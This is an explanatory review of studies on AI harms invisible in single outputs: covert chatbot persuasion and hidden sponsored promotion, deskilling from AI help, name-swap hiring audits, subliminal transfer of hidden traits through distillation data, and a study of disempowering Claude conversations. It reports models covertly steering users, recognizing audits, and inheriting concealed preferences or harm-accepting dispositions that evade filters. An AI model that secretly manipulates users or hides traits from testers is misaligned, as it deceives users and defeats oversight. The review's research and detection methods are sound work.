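Chatbots designed to influence users secretly don't always have a large effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an ordinary version. Eight weeks later, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

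The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift in support ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that shift may have been zero.

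The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

This accounts for only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who received that argument, it moved them by about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation did. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

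The timing favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still well under half the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is rough because the researchers didn't randomize who had a recent opening.

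The result is reassuring about this kind of covert persuasion, though a company could use more forceful instructions or train the model to persuade. Even an effect of one point could matter in a close election. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so usage figures wouldn't have shown a problem.

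Covert influence can be much stronger when the whole conversation is about the decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly designating a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

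No one could have reliably estimated the size of either effect from the instructions alone. To measure it, both teams had to compare people who used the persuasive chatbot with similar people who didn't. Users' ratings would have been misleading in the bookshop, because people were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, even when the chatbots were steering them.

It is less clear how much the steering harmed the people who chose the books. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, and the share who kept the book was similar in every group. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, that share fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

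## Help that lowers later unaided performance

A first-year associate at a law firm needs to know when a client's right to sue expires. The firm's model gives her the correct date, cites the right statute and explains the calculation clearly. The answer would pass every check on its content, and a senior partner would approve it too. But she hasn't worked out the deadline herself, and if she asks the model every time, she may still not be able to in a year.

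The model's answer is the same whether the associate works through the explanation or just copies the date, so a verifier that reads only the answer can't measure what she learns from it. To measure that, the firm has to give her a new problem to solve without the model and compare her result with those of associates who practiced another way.

### What a later test has to compare

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes the help a model gives during a task from the effect of practicing with it on later unaided performance. Suppose associates who practiced with the model solve 85% of new deadline problems with its help and 60% without it. The 25-point difference is what the model contributes at that moment, and it could be just as large if nobody's skill had changed. Suppose also that similar associates who practiced by hand solve 70% unaided. The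 10-point gap between the groups' unaided scores is the effect of practicing with the model instead of by hand. This gap doesn't mean that the model's users got worse. If both groups started at 50%, both improved, but the model's users improved half as much.

Performance with help can overstate how well people perform alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues had 124 people solve puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. In the middle phase, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated assistant reveal where one object belonged. The researchers used each person's speed in that phase to predict their speed in a final phase without help. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correct placements a minute, or about 6%, for people who had asked for help, and slightly too low for everyone else.

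### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the control group had no assistant. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes.

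The group with the assistant solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it, but they solved fewer and skipped more on the last three problems. The second experiment repeated the fractions test with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions, five with help and three without.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
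|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still reach three by asking the assistant. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

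In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had help, and the two groups then lost similar shares of participants. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance, while the gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be. So the evidence that people did worse alone is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more, although both effects appeared again in the reading experiment.

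How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use it. The 12% who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, and the assistant can't have helped them if they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though three easy problems hadn't revealed a difference. Similar self-selection could explain some of the low score among people who asked for answers.

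Everyone took the final test immediately after losing the assistant, so Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Some of the effect may also come from frustration at losing the assistant. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it contained only three solutions they had already seen, which is much less to lose than a tool that answers everything.

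### Programmers and high school students

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the group without it.

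The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to catch mistakes in model-written code. If this loss persists, an assistant whose code passes every test could gradually weaken the human review meant to catch what the tests miss.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practiced math with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that favored hints over full solutions, and some without AI. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than those who had never had access, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The tutor version largely avoided this loss.

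Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the students with the ordinary chatbot did better than the control group during practice and didn't realize that they had learned less. A school that relied on practice scores or student surveys would have kept the chatbot that harmed learning. The tutor prevented this loss, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

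Some longer-term evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Strömberg and colleagues. As Trattner describes it, the paper uses 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in China. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate depends on the assumption that those who took it up would otherwise have progressed like those who hadn't yet.

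### Feedback on how much help people took

Students can get around a tutor that withholds answers by opening another chatbot. Maier and colleagues tried leaving the answers available and showing people what they were giving up. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practice ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test alone. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the full answer only if someone asked.

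Some participants received short feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. Others earned points for doing the work themselves: ten for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

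| Practice condition | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People solved about 66% of the test problems across the two groups with feedback, and about 60% across the two AI groups without it. The feedback didn't stop people from asking for a full answer once, but it made those who had asked less likely to ask for the next one (56% of the time, compared with 70% without feedback). The points mostly made people use the assistant less, and there was no sign that this improved their test results.

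Maier and colleagues count the feedback as a success, and it probably did help. But they had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A conventional two-sided test would have narrowly missed significance, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, and 1 means no effect. The feedback groups also did about as well as people who had practiced without AI. Like the math tutor, the feedback seems to have prevented a loss without making practice with the assistant better than ordinary practice.

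### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Maier's team expected people given the plain assistant to do worse on the test than people given no AI, but found no significant difference (62% against 65%), possibly because people had to ask for a full answer and fewer than 40% of the plain assistant's users ever did. But the three-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is consistent with no loss and also with the six-point loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

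In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who had been given cheap help, expensive help or no help were equally accurate in the final phase. But the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no help. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Trattner also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it, and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

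Some kinds of help clearly improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which those who received math help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Help is more likely to look good when the alternative is struggling alone, as it was here, than when the alternative is a good lesson.

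Two tutoring trials from 2026 found opposite effects. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. If scores follow a bell curve, the first effect would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the second to about the 36th.

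The trials differ in the students' age, the teacher's role and the outcome, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Teacher-led sessions may give students fewer chances to have the model do their work, but that is only a guess. A school can't assume that a result from either trial will hold for its own students.

### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Researchers can study the same problem in medical experts at work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use image-detection AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This software isn't a language model, but it raises the same question, because a correct mark doesn't show what the doctor will notice without the software.

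Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

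In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The earlier rate of 28.4% without AI suggests that the doctors had become worse at unaided detection and that the software made up only part of the difference. A comparison limited to the later period would miss this decline and show only a benefit from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefits reported in randomized trials of the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

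A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the later period. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap because the time spent could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

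*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a Norwegian study, planned in advance, that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The data came from Gastronet, a national registry in which clinics routinely record their colonoscopies. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

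| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the study makes a large lasting loss unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

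Pedersen and colleagues used the registry to apply the same measure to 5,013 examinations over more than three years, adjusting for each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination. The registry would have recorded a decline even if no one had noticed a problem. But it counts polyps by size, as judged by eye, which is only a proxy for laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

The study also had no comparison group, and a registry can't supply one. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones reached the third phase an average of about 17 months after the first. They would normally improve over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

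The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors used to having AI may pay less attention on days without it, and recover once they stop using it altogether. In that case the Polish result would reflect a temporary habit more than a lost skill, though patients examined on those days would still be worse off.

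Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials to test their finding. One version would randomly assign doctors to start with or without AI, then swap the groups, and measure everyone's unaided detection during and after each period. A change such as the suspension of screening would then affect both groups at once.

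## Harms that no single output shows

Suppose a law firm uses a model to screen applicants for a paralegal job. The model rejects an applicant named Jamal because he has only a year of litigation experience. The reason is true and relevant, so a partner who reviews the decision approves it. The model might have accepted the same application under the name Greg, on the grounds that he already had a year of litigation experience, and that decision would also look reasonable. The partner would have to compare the two decisions to notice the unequal treatment, but the firm never received the second application.

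### Identical applications with different names

A paired audit tests whether a model that screens applications favors one group over another. The auditor copies an application, changes only the name or some other sign of the applicant's group, and submits both versions. After many pairs, the auditor compares how often the model selected each group. A firm could instead compare selection rates among its real applicants, but a gap might come from differences in their qualifications.

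Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models this way. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs for each model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

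GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates. If the model had no overall preference, chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

Only the total shows which group the model favored. A partner who happened to see just one of the 443 pairs would have concluded that the model favored Black applicants.

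None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison of men and women on 13 of the 14 models. The results varied widely:

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
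| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but the audit includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so their claim about that generation rests on a single model.

### How many applications an audit needs

If an auditor gives two separate groups of applications to a model, the number needed in each group is roughly

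(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 50% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 applications per group. A gap half as large would need about four times as many.

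The audit needs many applications partly because one group may get stronger applications by chance. Matched pairs remove this problem. For pairs, the expression in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of pairs in which the model gives different answers. If d is 10%, the audit needs about 306 pairs, or 612 applications instead of 3,120.

The saving depends on the model usually treating the two copies alike. If its answers to them were unrelated, d would be 50% and the audit would need 1,560 pairs, as many as before. GPT-3.5-turbo split only 5.8% of its pairs, so about 1,000 would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting its gap. (Pairs that share a job posting are less informative than unrelated ones, so the real number would be somewhat higher.)

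### Audits that disagree

Other audits have found different patterns. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, which describes a 2024 study, reports that White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of tests. That figure counts every test in which they were favored, however small the margin. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, found that models' ratings slightly favored women and non-White candidates.

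VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. An audit that compared only Black and White applicants could miss a pattern like this, because a gain for Black women could cancel out the loss for Black men.

These studies used different models, applications and questions, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question matters. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Some requests asked for a rating, some for a yes-or-no decision, and some for a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

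Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points in how often they were shortlisted (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2), which is fairly good evidence that any gap in these models' yes-or-no hiring decisions was small. The evidence from the rankings is less conclusive. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

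The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings at least as much as their names did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, so an auditor who always put the White-named candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Models can also recognize an audit. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked, usually described such requests as fairness tests. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. To disguise the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank candidates of different quality together, and gave each group an equal share of strong and weak applications. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of these requests mentioned a fairness test.

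The law firm can't rely on a published audit of the same model, because the firm's prompt and ranking method may produce a different result. Reviewing more individual rejections wouldn't replace an audit either. The firm should audit its complete screening system, and repeat the audit when it changes the model or the prompt.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Many developers train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment worked like this:

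1. They told a teacher that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers.
3. A filter removed any output that referred to owls or wasn't a properly formatted list.
4. They trained a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models, which are trained on a teacher model's output, chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues trained teacher models to behave badly, and these teachers passed the bad behavior on to students through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

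An inspector can't detect a teacher model's preference for owls from any one list of numbers, because a teacher with no interest in owls could have written the same list. The preference shows up in how often certain numbers appear across many lists. In *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026), for example, a teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a neutral teacher did.

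Ordinary sentences can also pass a preference from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's. The gain was still 18.1 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins, such as calling them "vicious bullies". The effect varied between animals, and for owls it was only 3.6 points, which could be chance.

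### Why the student changes

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the student starting with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher's base model. They prove that, in that case, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how training a student model on a teacher's numbers can transfer an unrelated trait. Suppose the model outputs the number u + v, its preference for owls is v, and both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its v to 1.2, so it outputs 2.2 instead of 2. A student that starts with both weights at 1 is then trained to output 2.2. Each weight contributes equally to the number, so training raises both to 1.1. The student's preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's, though it was trained only on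 numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer of traits through numbers depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or closely matched ones. In a student with a different base, the weights that produce numbers might have nothing to do with owls, so learning to write 2.2 needn't change the student's favorite animal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. A student trained on that teacher's numbers learns a similar vector because it helps predict them. When the researchers cancelled the student's vector, more than half of the trait's effect on its answers disappeared. For four animals, adding the vector didn't make the original model express the preference,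 and none of those preferences passed to students. Different models represent concepts in different ways, which would explain why a vector from one is of little use in another.

### When traits transfer

The effect can depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the system prompt was empty at testing, the rate was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

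Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed to students only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies to its models.

A trait can survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained each student model on number lists from its predecessor, starting each time from a fresh copy of the base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers' outputs mostly passed the filter, so these figures may be higher than usual.

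A shared base model may matter less when the training data is ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions answered science and mathematics questions, and the correct answers were used to train student models with different base models. Tang and Yen then tested the students on decisions in which the most effective option put people at risk.

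| Student | Avoided harm, after harm-avoiding teacher | Avoided harm, after harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite students barely differed. Vo and colleagues mention that text might succeed where numbers fail because different models represent ordinary language in more similar ways.

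### Checking the data and the student

Stricter filtering of individual outputs helps only partly. Kim and Choi repeatedly banned whichever digit or symbol revealed the teacher's preference, but the preference often reappeared in another one. When they banned all digits, a teacher that preferred snails wrote "Snail", and when they banned that word, it wrote "snai". Their widest ban cut the transfer to students to about a quarter of its original level. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers, but the students still differed in how often they avoided harm.

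Looking at the whole dataset works better. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared a suspect dataset with clean data. This method identified the hidden topic with a score of 0.83 when they knew which teacher model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

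The most direct check is to train a student model on the data and test it against a second student trained on data from a neutral teacher. The second student shows what the training would have done anyway. This is another paired comparison, of two models instead of two applications.

Testers can still miss a harm if they ask the wrong questions. Tang and Yen's student models differed greatly in their decisions about risk, but showed no consistent difference on standard tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation student models never mentioned owls when the system prompt was empty, although measurements of their internal calculations still showed a trace of the trait.

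If nobody knows which trait to look for, the developer can compare how several datasets from the same teacher change a student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains copies of one base model on different tasks and looks for a change that is nearly the same in all of them. Suppose three datasets move the weights 0, 5 and 10 units toward coding skill, but 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units toward liking owls. The average change is 5 units for coding and 1 for owls. Dividing each average by the variance across datasets gives 0.3 for coding and 150 for owls, so the small but consistent change stands out.

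The developer can then exaggerate that change and see what the model starts talking about. In tests on animal preferences, Egan and colleagues identified the hidden animals this way and suppressed the preferences with little effect on the model's other abilities. The method assumes that the trait affects every dataset more evenly than any useful skill does. It always finds some change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to judge whether the change reflects a harmful trait or an ordinary skill.

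## Instruments for harm that the output does not show

A developer can look for a hidden trait by testing the model, but no test of the model shows whether a user regretted a message or a patient got better. That takes evidence from outside the output, and most of it comes from five instruments:

| Instrument | What it makes visible | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Patterns across many chats | They stop where the chat stops |
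| Follow-up of users | What happened afterwards | People who came to harm may not answer |
| Randomized trials | What the AI caused | Small effects and rare events need huge samples |
| Registries | Trends over years | They have no comparison group |
| Incident reports | Serious individual cases | Somebody has to notice the harm and link it to the AI |

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for disempowerment, which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a delusion creates severe potential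 for distorted beliefs, and one that scripts a user's messages to a partner creates potential for distorted actions.

To protect privacy, models did most of the reading:

1. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential.
3. The larger model also wrote short descriptions of the behavior it had found.
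4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group for the researchers.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

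These rates are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. False alarms could outnumber real cases, as with fabricated citations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be false. The study is better evidence of what the patterns look like, and which subjects they cluster in, than of how common they are.

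The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the model had drafted, which they later regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no regret to express.

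A transcript can also suggest harm that didn't occur. Suppose the model calls a user's partner abusive and the user leaves. The user may have given up a good relationship or escaped a dangerous one, and the transcript contains only the user's account.

Users' ratings did little to reveal these harms. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated well below average, presumably because those users had already noticed the problem.

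### What privacy costs the researcher

Because of privacy rules, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person from the advice to its result. The rules also limit how long Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations, so they had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. Disempowerment potential rose in those conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

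Linking each user's conversations would help with both problems and would be especially useful for harm that builds up over weeks. But it would raise serious privacy concerns. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so a linked log would amount to a file on people's illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, which a leak or a court order could expose. People who expect to be monitored may also stop confiding, which would remove both the evidence and any benefit they got from confiding.

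Summaries reduce the number of people who see a conversation, but the company still has to store and process it. A reasonable compromise is to count patterns within single conversations for all users, and link a user's conversations only if that user has volunteered and can withdraw. Volunteers may differ from other users, so their results may not apply to everyone else.

### Better charts and unchanged patients

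Anderson and colleagues point out that chatbot companies rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. Clinics can find this out more easily because they already keep records and can phone their patients.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o in the studies described here. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore its advice. In early 2025, Penda randomly chose half its clinicians to have the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares visits with and without the tool, about 40,000 in total. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

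A larger follow-up study from later that year, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Callers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. A panel of doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

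| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from charts | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | About 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan with AI |
| What happened to patients | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Patients with no outcome | About 61% | About 1% |

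The charts improved in both studies, but neither found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the later trial, the raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but the odds were 23% lower after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, which may explain the reversal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

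Part of the improvement in the charts may have been better writing. The doctors who did the grading in the first study didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they could judge only what the clinicians had written down. By the end of that study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without, so some clinicians with the tool may have given the same care but described it more fully.

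The errors may still matter even if no harm appears within 14 days. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke.

Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that prevented needless antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure.

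### How many people a study needs

The sample-size formula for hiring audits has a counterpart for averages. With the same significance level and power, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. With d = 0.2, the size of the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week sycophancy trial, this gives 15.68/0.04, or about 390.

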